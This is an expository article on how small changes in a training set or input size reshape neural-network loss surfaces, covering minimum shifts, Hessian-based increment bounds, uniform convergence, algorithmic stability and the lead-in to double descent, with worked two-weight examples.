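# Loss-surface sensitivity: how small changes in dataset or input size can break trained neural networks

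## What a loss surface is and how data changes it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its loss surface gives its average error on a dataset for every setting of those weights, and training searches for a low point on that surface. Because the error is averaged over the examples in the dataset, changing the dataset changes the surface. Weights at a low point of the old surface may be partway up a slope of the new one, and a network that worked well can then fail. The change can be as small as one extra training example, a corrected label or a slightly larger image. Whether such a change has no noticeable effect or ruins the network depends largely on the shape of the surface, as an example with two weights can show.

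### The surface, with two weights

Write n for the number of training examples, p for the number of weights and d for the number of input values per example. An example is an input x together with a target y, the answer that the network should give. The loss of one example, ℓᵢ(w), measures how far the network's output lies from the target when the weights are w; a common choice is the squared difference. The training loss is the average over the training set:

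L(w) = (1/n) [ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)]

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define the "loss landscape" as the graph of this function for one given set of examples, so the data is part of the definition. Users of a network care about the population loss, which is the expected loss over the distribution the examples come from. Nobody can compute it exactly when the distribution is unknown, so people estimate it on examples held out of training.

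A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has only two weights, so its loss surface can be plotted with w₁ increasing to the east, w₂ increasing to the north, and the loss as height. If the model has two training examples, input (1, 1) with target 2 and input (1, 1.01) with target 2.01, the weights (1, 1) fit both exactly. The surface is then a long, straight valley that runs almost exactly from northwest to southeast. Both inputs have nearly equal entries, so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount hardly changes either prediction.

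The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. For squared error averaged over two examples, H equals XᵀX, where the rows of X are the two inputs. Its eigenvalues are about 4.02 (across the valley) and 0.000025 (along it). Moving a distance t from the minimum along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λt²/2. A step of 0.1 across the valley therefore raises the loss by about 0.02, while the same increase along the valley requires a step of about 40.

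Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a point, and researchers usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue, here 4.02. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero is flat. Both notions depend on the scale of the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) give the standard warning about this in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, for networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same, but a step of a given length in weight space then has a quite different effect. Researchers also dispute whether flatness predicts robustness at all.

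A basin is a connected region of low loss around a minimum. With two weights, it is a hollow that would hold water, but this picture is less reliable with thousands or billions of weights. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed full Hessians of small networks, including one with about 5,000 weights. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, a few were large, and some small negative ones remained after training had stopped making progress. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss still falls in some direction, so the point where training stopped is closer to a saddle than to a true minimum.

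The loss surfaces of large language models look more like actual basins. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved such models along random directions in weight space. Benchmark scores held steady up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed almost at once. But these scores only count right and wrong answers, and an answer can stay right while the model's probabilities change. With likelihood-based measures, they found a smooth surface with no sharp rim.

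Two-dimensional plots in the style of Li and colleagues show the loss on one flat slice through a trained solution, usually along two random directions rescaled to the size of the network's weights. They give a fair idea of the average curvature there but hide the rare directions in which the curvature is far from average. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) found Hessian eigenvalues from −16.4 to 5,007.9 at the point where training ended for an image classifier with 855,770 weights. That point is a saddle because it has both negative and positive eigenvalues, but it looked like a minimum in the random slice.

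### Four changes that go by similar names

"More data" and "bigger inputs" can each refer to several different operations. Duplicating every training example doubles the number of examples, n, but leaves the average loss, and therefore the surface, unchanged. By itself, n sets only each example's share of the average, 1/n. The rest depends on which examples the dataset contains, so swapping one photograph for another or correcting one label can change the surface while n stays the same.

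The number of input values, d, is part of the network's design. Adding a third input value to the two-weight model adds a third weight. If a network's first layer has h neurons, each connected to every input value, one more input value adds h weights, by the count that Petersen and Zech use. The old and new surfaces then lie over weight spaces of different dimension, so testing the old weights on the new surface requires choosing values for the extra ones first. Changes in n and d can also move a model across the interpolation threshold, where it has just enough freedom to fit every training example.

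Input size is the height and width of an image, the length of a sequence or the resolution of a grid given to a network whose weights stay fixed. Many convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, can use the same weights on images 224 and 320 pixels wide. The weight space stays the same, but each example's loss changes because the same weights act on a different array of numbers. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of values in it, which for a fully connected network changes d and requires new weights.

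### Three ways for good weights to go bad

Suppose training has ended at weights w*, a minimum of the old loss surface. When the data changes, the loss at w* may rise. If the weights are frozen, this is the only danger. A frozen network can be harmed by having to handle new examples or inputs of a new size, but not by edits to the old training set, which don't change its outputs.

The minimum may also move, so that retraining the network from the start or fine-tuning it (continuing training from w*) leads to different weights. Or the basin around w* may disappear, in which case training that starts at w* ends up at a distant minimum.

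A small change in the data can barely raise the loss at the old weights and still move the minimum far away. In the two-weight model, raising the second target by about one percent, from 2.01 to 2.03, increases the loss at the old weights (1, 1) from 0 to only 0.0002. But an exact fit now requires w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 1.01w₂ = 2.03, so 0.01w₂ = 0.03 and the new weights are (−1, 3). At the input (1, 0) the prediction equals w₁, so retraining changes it from 1 to −1.

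### How far the minimum moves

A short calculation predicts moves like this one. Let w* be a minimum of L, and add one example with loss ℓ. The new average is (nL + ℓ)/(n + 1). Multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so it is enough to minimise L + ℓ/n. At the new minimum, w* + Δ, the gradient must vanish:

∇L(w* + Δ) + (1/n) ∇ℓ(w* + Δ) = 0

The old gradient was zero at w*, so for small Δ the first term is about HΔ. The second is about g/n, where g is the new example's gradient at the old weights; the error in that step is of order 1/n², and the first-order result drops it. Solving for Δ gives

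Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g / n

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this formula from robust statistics to modern machine-learning models. Statisticians call −H⁻¹g the influence of the example, and *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) describes influence as n times the change caused by adding one observation. Removing an example reverses the sign. If an example's input or label changes, g is the new gradient minus the old one.

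The shift can be computed separately along each eigenvector of H. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the minimum moves by −1/(nλ) times the component of g in that direction. In the two-weight example, the relabelled point has a gradient of length 0.057 at (1, 1), nearly all of it across the valley, and that component moves the minimum by only 0.057/(2 × 4.02), or 0.007. The component along the valley is only about 0.00014, but dividing it by 2 × 0.000025 gives a move of 2.8. The formula gives the shift (−2, 2) exactly in this case because the surface is quadratic and its Hessian does not depend on the targets.

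Koh and Liang tested the predictions on real models by removing influential training examples one at a time and training again. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 examples and 7,840 weights, the predicted and actual changes in a test example's loss matched closely. For a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, which had not fully converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and they continued training from the existing weights, so the result tells us about how a nearby minimum moves and much less about retraining from scratch.

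The formula uses H⁻¹, which is a problem for larger networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if H is invertible, a small enough reweighting of the data leaves exactly one minimum near the old one. Deep networks have Hessians that are not invertible, so the formula has no definite value for them. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to every eigenvalue, which amounts to a penalty for moving away from w*. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their convolutional network, and the same constant in the two-weight example would reduce the predicted shift from 2.8 to about 0.01. The damped formula therefore suits training that keeps the weights close to their old values, but it can badly understate the effect of retraining without that constraint.

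Some directions are flat because the network has more weights than training examples. Sagun and colleagues argue that once a network fits its training data well, H is approximately a sum of n simple matrices that each contribute curvature in one direction, which leaves at least p − n eigenvalues near zero when p exceeds n. According to *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), the zero-loss solutions then generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. In the two-weight model, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss on the first example, and adding the second example reduces the line to a point. A network with a million weights, one output and 50,000 examples would have a 950,000-dimensional set of zero-loss solutions, and another example would remove one dimension. Because such a network has no single minimum, where retraining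 ends depends on the starting point and the training algorithm as well as on the data.

### When the basin disappears

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a clear example of a basin that disappears. Its model has depth three and a penalty on large weights. The loss surface has one minimum where the model has learned a pattern, another at zero where it has learned nothing, and a saddle between them. As the penalty grows past a critical strength, the learned minimum and the saddle merge and disappear, leaving only the minimum at zero. This does not happen in a model of depth two.

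The data is fixed in that analysis, but changing it can have the same effect. For example, three layers that share a single weight w give an output of w³ for input 1. Training them towards a target y with the penalty w² means minimising (w³ − y)² + w². Lowering y from 1 to 0.8 moves a minimum of this loss from w ≈ 0.85 to w ≈ 0.67 and reduces its curvature from 7.2 to 1.7. Below y ≈ 0.77 this minimum disappears, and gradient descent from the old weight leads to w = 0, where the model outputs zero for every input. The shift formula gives some warning of this, because λ is in the denominator and the predicted move grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero. Once the minimum has disappeared, the formula no longer applies.

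*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) proves that minima persist across samples under certain conditions. At every point where the gradient of the population loss is zero, all the Hessian eigenvalues must be at least a fixed distance from zero. The number of examples n must also exceed roughly p log p, where p is the number of parameters, and the loss must meet some technical conditions. Then, with high probability, the zero-gradient points of the training loss match those of the population loss one to one, and each match is of the same type, such as a minimum or a saddle. Two large samples from the same distribution would therefore give training losses with matching minima. Deep networks tend to miss both the eigenvalue and sample-size conditions, because they often have many eigenvalues near zero and more weights than examples. Their minima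 may well persist anyway, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Flat directions and steep ones

Along a direction with curvature λ, noise of size t in the weights raises the loss by λt²/2, while a change in the data moves the minimum by an amount proportional to 1/λ. In a flat direction, where λ is small, noise therefore raises the loss only slightly, but a change in the data can move the minimum far. The reverse is true in a steep direction. In the two-weight model, raising both targets by 0.02 creates a pull that is nearly all across the valley, so the minimum moves only to (1.02, 1). Raising the second target alone by 0.02 moves it to (−1, 3).

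The parameters can move far along a flat direction, but an added example moves them that way only if its gradient has a component in that direction. An example that the model already fits exactly has zero squared-error gradient, so it doesn't move the parameters at all. Koh and Liang saw the harmful combination of a flat direction and a gradient along it when they altered training images to make a classifier fail. The alterations pushed the images in directions in which the training data varied little.

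A long move along the valley harms predictions only on some inputs. In the relabelling example, neither training prediction changed by more than 0.02. The damage appeared at (1, 0), which is unlike both training inputs, and the valley was flat only because the training set contained no input like it. Adding (1, 0) with target 1 as a third training example raises the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian from 0.000025 to about 0.29, and the same relabelling then moves the minimum only to about (1.00, 1.01). A direction can be flat on the training loss but steep on the population loss, and measurements on the training set alone will not show the difference.

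### The loss as a function of the input

When the weights are fixed and one input varies, the loss is a different function, defined over the d dimensions of the input. This surface matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In the two-weight model, the slope of the output with respect to the weights is x, and its slope with respect to the input is w. Moving along the valley of the weight surface from (1, 1) to the retrained weights (−1, 3) barely changed the loss, but it increased the length of w from 1.41 to 3.16. This more than doubled the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on the output.

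Chen and colleagues connect the two surfaces through a network's first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the weights by δW adds δW·x to the result, and changing the input by δx adds W·δx. If W can produce every possible result, some δx has exactly the same effect on that input as a given δW, so a harmful weight change implies that a harmful input change exists. However, the matching δx may have to be large where W shrinks its inputs strongly. The match also holds for only one input at a time, whereas a weight change affects every example.

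## Theorems on adding one more training example

The shift formula gives the distance a minimum moves when the training set gains an example. A companion question is how much the height of the surface changes, both at the minimum and around it. Write Lₙ(w) for the training loss on n examples and ℓ(w) for the loss of a new one. The new average is (nLₙ + ℓ)/(n + 1), and subtracting the old average leaves

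Lₙ₊₁(w) − Lₙ(w) = [ℓ(w) − Lₙ(w)] / (n + 1)

This difference is the one-example increment. The identity holds exactly for any model at any weights. The surface rises wherever the new example's loss is above the old average and falls wherever it is below. If 10,000 examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the new one has a loss of 5, the average rises by 4.9/10,001, or about 0.0005. Removing an example changes the surface by (Lₙ − ℓ)/(n − 1), and relabelling one changes it by the example's new loss minus its old loss, divided by n.

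The increment depends on the weights. In the two-weight model of the previous section, with the original targets, suppose we add the input (1, 0) with target 1. Its loss is (w₁ − 1)². At the trained weights (1, 1), every loss is zero, so the increment is zero. At (−1, 3), less than three units away, the new example's loss is 4 and the old average is 0.0002, so the surface rises by about 1.33. A useful theorem must therefore bound the increment over a whole specified region of weight space.

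The loss surface can fail to converge even when the increments shrink like 1/n. Steps of size c/n in the same direction add up to about 0.69c as the dataset grows from n to 2n examples, however large n is. If the 10,000 examples with average loss 0.1 gain another 10,000 that each have a loss of 5, the average at those weights rises to 2.55, although no single step exceeds 0.0005. For the surface to converge, the new examples must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, so that the increases and decreases cancel.

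### A bound for fully connected networks

Kiselev and Grabovoy (2024), in *Unraveling the Hessian*, bound the increment near a minimum for classifiers with fully connected layers and rectified linear units. They assume that some point w* is a local minimum of both the old and the new training loss. This is a strong assumption, because if both average losses have zero gradient at w*, the new example's loss must too. By the shift formula, the minimum then does not move, so the theorem describes only how the surface around it changes.

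With the gradients gone, a second-order expansion around w* leaves two contributions to the increment. One is the gap between the new example's loss and the old average at w*. The other is the difference between the new example's Hessian and the average Hessian, multiplied by the squared distance from w*. Suppose no example's loss at w* exceeds M, no example's Hessian there has an eigenvalue larger than K, and w lies within a distance R of w*. Then

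|Lₙ₊₁(w) − Lₙ(w)| ≤ 2(M + KR²) / (n + 1)

Most of the work in the paper goes into finding K. Let the network have D layers, let each layer's weight matrix stretch a vector by at most a factor S, and let no input be longer than r. Kiselev and Grabovoy prove that one can take

K = √2 [D r² S²ᴰ + S²(S²ᴰ − 1)/(S² − 1)]

The exponent 2D makes K grow very fast with depth. With pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, as in the paper, a 28-by-28 image has a squared length of at most 784. If S = 2, K is then about 5.7 million with five layers and about 12 billion with ten. For the five-layer network and 10,000 examples, the curvature term in the bound falls below 0.01 only within a distance of 0.003 of the minimum. The formula shows what could make the increment large (depth, large weights, inputs with a large norm, and distance from the minimum), but it is far too loose to certify that a real network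 is safe.

Width affects K through S. If the layers have width h and no single weight is larger than s in size, then S is at most hs, and K grows roughly as D(hs)²ᴰ. At fixed s, doubling the width of a five-layer network multiplies this by 1,024. Kiselev and Grabovoy argue that wider networks have smaller weights, so hs will probably be below 1. That seems optimistic, because common initialisation schemes allow weights up to about 1/√h in size, which gives hs = √h, or 8 at width 64. The problem comes from bounding a whole matrix by its largest weight, since a wide matrix with small entries of mixed sign stretches vectors by much less than hs.

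The theorem also relies on two approximations. It drops all terms of the expansion beyond the second order, and it keeps only the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, omitting the part that comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. The part it keeps has no negative eigenvalues, whereas Sagun and colleagues found some in the Hessians of trained networks. Both approximations are reasonable close to a well-fitted minimum and get worse with distance from it.

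### The test on handwritten digits

To check the theory, Kiselev and Grabovoy trained networks on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for ten passes through the data. They then held the weights fixed, added the images to the average one at a time, and recorded the absolute increment at each step. They did this 100 times, averaged the results and smoothed the curves. One series of networks had five layers and widths from 4 to 64, and the other had a width of 16 and from 1 to 10 hidden layers.

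The increments shrank as the number of images grew. Deeper networks had somewhat larger increments, which agrees with the direction of the bound, but wider networks had smaller ones, which contradicts the bound's dependence on h at fixed s. The pattern also held on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and when a pretrained vision transformer first turned the images into features.

These curves barely test the Hessian bound, because the exact identity already predicts them. At fixed weights, the average size of ℓ − Lₙ soon settles to a constant, and dividing it by n + 1 gives a 1/n decline. A network with random weights would also show a 1/n decline. The measurements were made at the trained weights, so the distance R was zero and the curvature term contributed nothing. The architectures differed in the spread of losses across images, and Kiselev and Grabovoy point out that the wider networks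 reached lower losses. The network had also trained on all 10,000 images, so none of them were new to it. Testing the curvature term would require moving a known distance from the trained weights and checking whether the increment grows with the square of that distance.

The same group has since derived Hessian bounds for other architectures. Meshkov, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2024), in *ConvNets Landscape Convergence*, estimate the norm of the Hessian for networks with one- and two-dimensional convolutions. Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, derive the Hessian of a full transformer block, the unit that language models stack repeatedly. Their formulas agree with automatic differentiation to within about two parts in ten million. In the self-attention part, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others, the largest terms in the bound grow as the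 sixth power of the size of the input, so doubling that size multiplies them by 64. Some terms also shrink as the sequence gets longer. Bounds like these can replace K in an increment bound, with the same factor of 1/(n + 1) in front.

### Averaging over a neighbourhood

A bound at one point, or a worst case over a ball, may not describe typical nearby weights well. Kiselev, Meshkov and Grabovoy (2026), in *Robust Convergence of Loss Landscapes through Distributional Averaging*, therefore average the squared increment over weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on a local minimum, with standard deviation σ in every direction. They prove that this average falls at least as fast as 1/(n + 1)², and conclude that loss surfaces converge "quadratically fast" as the dataset grows.

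The word "quadratically" refers to the squaring of the increment. If the increment is c/n, its square is c²/n², so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 cuts the squared increment by a factor of 100 and the increment itself by a factor of 10, the same as in the 2024 bound. Up to a constant, the square root of the new bound is σ²pK/n, where σ²p is the mean squared distance of the sampled weights from the minimum and so corresponds to R² in the 2024 bound. The new bound's rate is no faster, but it applies to the average over a whole neighbourhood.

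To second order, the increment near w* consists of a constant a (the gap in value at w*), a slope term from the new example's gradient, and a curvature term. Kiselev and colleagues keep only the curvature term, which is a weak step in the derivation. They drop the constant by assuming that the old and new losses at w* are about equal, and they also leave out the slope. But all three terms carry the same factor of 1/(n + 1), so a larger dataset does not make the dropped terms negligible relative to the curvature term. Close to the minimum, the curvature term is even the smallest of the three. After squaring and averaging, the constant contributes a², which does not depend on σ, the slope contributes a term in σ², and the curvature on its own contributes only a term in σ⁴. The 1/n² rate still holds when the missing terms are restored, but the formula for the size of the change does not.

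Their experiments used small networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. In two-dimensional slices of the loss surface, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) narrowed the valleys of convolutional networks, and dropout (which switches off random units during training) widened them again. The averaged increment depended strongly on σ. They plotted the squared increment at 1, 50 and 100 examples, and it became smoother and more concentrated near the minimum, but they did not fit a rate to it.

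Kiselev and colleagues also suggest treating a dataset as large enough once the averaged increment falls below some threshold. By the exact identity, the increment will eventually fall below any threshold for any fixed set of weights with finite losses, including those of a network that has learned nothing. The criterion can therefore show that the next example hardly matters to the average, but not that the network has seen enough examples to do its job.

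### Probing only the steepest directions

Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, restore the constant and the slope. They also restrict the sampling of weights to the m directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues, because most directions around a trained network are nearly flat. Their theorem keeps the 1/(n + 1)² rate for the mean squared increment and replaces the dependence on the number of weights with a dependence on m.

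They tried this on a transformer with 107 million weights, usually computing the loss on eight text sequences. For σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.001, the mean squared increment along the steep directions was nearly the same as in the full space, although there was fewer than one steep direction per million weights. At σ = 0.01 the two no longer matched, and the result depended on how many directions they used. They interpret the match at small scales as evidence that a few steep directions preserve the signal of the whole space.

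There is a simpler explanation. In their quadratic model, the mean squared increment over m directions is

a² + σ²‖c‖² + aσ² tr(A) + (σ⁴/4) [2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²]

Here a is again the change in value at the centre of the cloud, c is the part of the new loss's gradient along the sampled directions, A is the change in the Hessian along them, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Only the a² term has no factor of σ, and it does not depend on the choice of directions. As σ shrinks, the result therefore approaches a² whether the probe samples the flattest directions, random directions, or only the centre.

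The distances suggest that this is what happened. A Gaussian cloud in m directions has a typical radius of σ√m. At σ = 0.001, the full-space cloud lies about 10 units from the trained weights, and the steep-direction cloud lies less than 0.01 units away. The two probes move distances that differ a thousandfold but still agree to within numerical noise, most likely because neither movement contributes much. The agreement also held when σ changed tenfold, which changes the σ² terms by a factor of 100. It failed at the largest scale, where terms that depend on direction should start to matter.

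This remains an inference, because Kiselev and Grabovoy plot |a| against the number of sequences but do not calculate how much of the mean squared increment a² accounts for. They could easily settle the question by subtracting a² from both measurements and comparing what is left, or by repeating the experiment with the same number of random directions. If random directions match the full space equally well, the match has nothing to do with steepness.

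Two other results in the paper fit the same reading. The unsquared increment at the centre, |a|, fell more slowly with n than the averaged squares did, and the squares were orders of magnitude smaller, as expected if they were close to a². The proof that the steepest directions give the strongest signal assumes that a and c are both zero, so it covers only the σ⁴ term, which is the hardest to see at small σ. The set-up also differs from the theory, which centres the cloud on a minimum of the loss on the n examples. A checkpoint from step 3,500 of ordinary training is unlikely to be a minimum for any particular eight sequences.

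One practical result does not depend on this dispute. The quadratic approximation was accurate up to about σ = 0.001. Within that range, the formula above is about 18,000 times faster than random sampling, once the steep directions (about 18 seconds) and the coefficients (another two seconds) have been computed.

### When the minima themselves persist

The theorems so far either assume a shared minimum or apply only near a minimum of the old loss. Mei and colleagues prove that minima persist under conditions on the loss and the number of examples. The previous section outlined their result, and the rates behind it show how much data it needs.

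With high probability, the gradients of the training loss and the population loss differ by at most τ√(Cp log n / n) everywhere in a ball of weights, and their Hessians differ by at most τ²√(Cp log n / n). τ measures how noisy the gradient and Hessian of a single random example are, and C is a constant that depends on the size of the ball and the required probability. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, extreme gradients and curvatures must be rare, and the Hessian must change smoothly with the weights.

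If the slopes and curvatures of two surfaces are close everywhere, their minima and saddles should correspond, unless some of them are nearly flat. The eigenvalue condition rules out nearly flat ones by requiring every Hessian eigenvalue to be at least η away from zero wherever the population gradient is shorter than some ε. With somewhat more data than the one-to-one match needs, the two points in each matched pair lie within (2τ/η)√(Cp log n / n) of each other.

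For a million weights, the match needs about 14 million examples (p log p), not counting constants, which can be large. The requirement contains a factor τ⁴/η², where η is the smallest permitted curvature, so halving η can quadruple the number of examples needed. If η is a hundredth of τ², the factor is 10,000.

When the conditions do hold, they remove the weak point of the 2024 increment bound, its assumption that the old and new losses share a minimum. Every minimum of the training loss has a curvature of at least η/2 in all directions. By the shift formula, one more example with gradient g at the old minimum therefore moves that minimum by at most about 2‖g‖/(ηn), and the basin around it does not disappear. Mei and colleagues verify their conditions for several simple models. For a classifier with a single smooth neuron, for instance, the training loss has only one local minimum in the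 ball once n exceeds a constant times d log d, and gradient descent finds it.

The theorem does not cover overparameterised networks, which have more weights than training examples, because they violate its sample-size condition. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, √(p log n / n) is about 15, so even if the formula applied, it would allow the training gradient to differ from the population gradient by 15 times the noise level of a single example. Networks with rectified linear units also violate the smoothness condition, because the slope of the output jumps when a unit switches on or off.

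The eigenvalue condition also fails, even with infinite data. The rescaling of layers described in the previous section does not change the output of a rectified linear network. The population loss is therefore constant along a curve through every minimum with non-zero weights in those layers, so its Hessian, if it exists at such a minimum, has a zero eigenvalue there.

Li, Tang and Wakin (2019) later relaxed some of these conditions in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*. They allow zero eigenvalues at saddles, provided that another eigenvalue there is clearly negative. Minima have no negative eigenvalues, so all of their eigenvalues must still be clearly positive. When rotating the solution leaves the loss unchanged, they treat all the rotated copies as a single point, which removes the flat directions caused by rotation. One could try the same for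 layer rescaling, but this would not remove flat directions that exist because the training set has too few examples to determine the weights.

*Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2018) proves a gradient bound that does not depend on the number of weights, p, for certain smooth models built on a single weighted sum of the inputs. The gap between the training and population gradients depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs and shrinks as 1/√n, even if p is larger than n. In these models, a small population gradient also guarantees a population loss close to the best possible. Retraining on slightly different data might then lead to quite different weights, but any point where training converges would be nearly as good as any other. For large networks, this kind of guarantee is more useful than one about the position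 of minima. However, the paper also shows that no such dimension-free bound on the gradients is possible in the worst case, even for a single rectified linear unit. It recovers one only by adding an assumption about the distribution of the data.

### One dimension fewer for each example

When a network has more weights than examples, it makes more sense to follow the whole set of zero-loss weights than a single minimum. *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that this set has dimension p − n, as described in the previous section, for networks with smooth activation functions, one output and squared error, provided that the set is not empty. The result holds generically, meaning possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. The dimension is p − n because fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation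 normally removes one dimension. Where the equations are independent, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros, so adding an example that the network can fit turns one flat direction into a curved one.

Cooper also shows that zero-loss weights exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples and the activation function is suitable. A network with several outputs has to satisfy one equation per output for each example, so with ten outputs every new example removes ten dimensions from the set of zero-loss weights. A network can therefore have more weights than examples but fewer weights than equations. For example, a million images and 1,000 outputs give a billion equations, which is more than the number of weights in many image classifiers. The result does not carry over directly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because with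 ordinary labels cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so no finite weights have zero loss.

The zero-loss set loses only one of its 950,000 dimensions, but this doesn't determine how far the old weights are from the smaller set. Suppose the network's output on the new example is wrong by e. To correct it while keeping zero loss on the old examples, the weights have to move along the old zero-loss set. To first order, the shortest such move has length |e| divided by the length of v, where v is the part of the output's gradient that lies along that set. If the new example depends on the weights in almost the same way as the old ones do, v is tiny, so the move is long.

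The two-weight model shows both effects. The weights that fit the first example form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Adding a second example, with input (1, 1.01) and target 2.03, reduces this line to the point (−1, 3), a loss of one dimension, as Cooper's theorem predicts. That point is far from (1, 1), even though the error on the new example there is only 0.02. The output's gradient is (1, 1.01), and its component along the line has length 0.0071, so the weights must move 0.02/0.0071, or about 2.8, to remove the error while still fitting the first example.

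### Swapping an example and training again

The increment describes the surface at given weights, but people usually want to know what a retrained network will do, which algorithmic stability addresses directly. In *Stability and generalization* (2002), Bousquet and Elisseeff call a training method uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any possible example by at most a fixed constant. Swapping an example can then change the loss by at most twice that constant, because the old and new datasets are identical once the swapped example is removed from each. Later work often defines stability by the swap directly, and here β is the largest change in loss that a swap can cause. The training loss, averaged over random datasets, is within β of the population loss.

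The bound can be derived in two steps when the loss has a single well-curved minimum. Suppose the training loss has curvature of at least λ in every direction at all weights, before and after the swap, and no example's gradient is longer than G. Swapping one example changes the gradient at the old minimum by at most 2G/n, so the minimum moves by at most 2G/(λn). The loss on any example then changes by at most 2G²/(λn). This bound again shrinks as 1/n, but it is now larger when the flattest direction has less curvature. Adding a penalty on large weights guarantees such a λ if the loss without the penalty is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards.

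The bound can be very loose when the loss is nearly flat in one direction. For the relabelling in the two-weight model, dividing the actual change in the gradient (0.028) by the smallest eigenvalue (0.000025) gives a bound of about 1,100 on how far the minimum can move. The minimum moves by only 2.8, because the gradient points almost entirely across the valley. In an overparameterised network without a penalty, λ is zero and this argument gives no bound.

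In *Train faster, generalize better* (2016), Hardt, Recht and Singer analyzed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one or a few random examples at a time. They compared two training runs that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same random order, on datasets of n examples that differ in one place. The weights stay identical until the runs first draw the swapped example. If each step uses one random example, the runs draw the swapped one with probability 1/n per step. Each such draw moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2αG, where α is the step size and G bounds the size of the loss gradient on any example. For smooth convex losses and small enough steps, the other steps never widen the gap. After T steps, the expected gap is therefore at most 2αGT/n, and the expected change in any example's loss is at most 2αG²T/n.

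This result needs no lower limit on curvature, so flat directions do not weaken it. Instead, the bound grows with training time. With α = 0.01 and G = 1, it is 0.02 after one pass through the data (T = n) and 2 after 100 passes. If the number of passes and the step size are fixed, more data does not improve the bound. The convexity assumption also fails for neural networks. Where the surface curves downwards, ordinary steps can push the two runs further apart, and a small early difference may grow over the rest of training.

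Stability has an advantage over all the results about increments and matching minima because it concerns the trained network itself. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) draw the same distinction between their own subject, the change in the training loss as a function, and changes in the trained model and its predictions.

### Small changes in the average, different answers

The increment bounds all assume a limit on curvature that does not depend on n. The exact identity holds at a fixed point without this assumption, but any statement about a neighbourhood needs it. If curvature grows with dataset size, as some measurements suggest, the increment away from the minimum can shrink more slowly than 1/n. For example, if curvature grew like √n, the increment bound would fall only as 1/√n.

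After retraining or fine-tuning, a model's predictions can change even if its average loss hardly does. Suppose a two-class classifier has 10,000 test examples, and its probability for the correct class on one of them falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Its answer changes from right to wrong, but the cross-entropy loss on that example rises by only 0.04, and the average rises by 0.000004. Even a fall from 0.99 to 0.01 would add only 0.0005 to the average.

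So a guarantee that the average loss changes by no more than 0.001 still allows about 250 borderline flips or two confident ones. It allows many more if other examples improve, because increases and decreases in loss cancel in the average.

Uniform stability is stronger here because it limits the change on every example. With two classes, a correct answer flips only if its probability falls from q to below one half, which raises the loss by more than log 2q. No swap can flip a correct answer given with probability 0.9 if β is below 0.59. For one given with probability 0.51, β must be below 0.02. The bound for stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses applies to an average over the randomness of training, so even at 0.02 it limits how often such flips can occur but doesn't rule them out in a particular run.

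## Theory of the ratio between examples and dimensions

The bound for swapping one example, 2G²/(λn), grows without limit as the smallest curvature λ approaches zero. In linear regression on random inputs, λ depends mainly on the ratio of n to d and is nearly zero when n and d are about equal. Near that ratio, a few more examples or input values can ruin a model that worked well. As n grows, the test error can fall, climb to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent. The name is recent, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) points to much older plots of error against n with the same peak.

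### The error of minimum-norm regression

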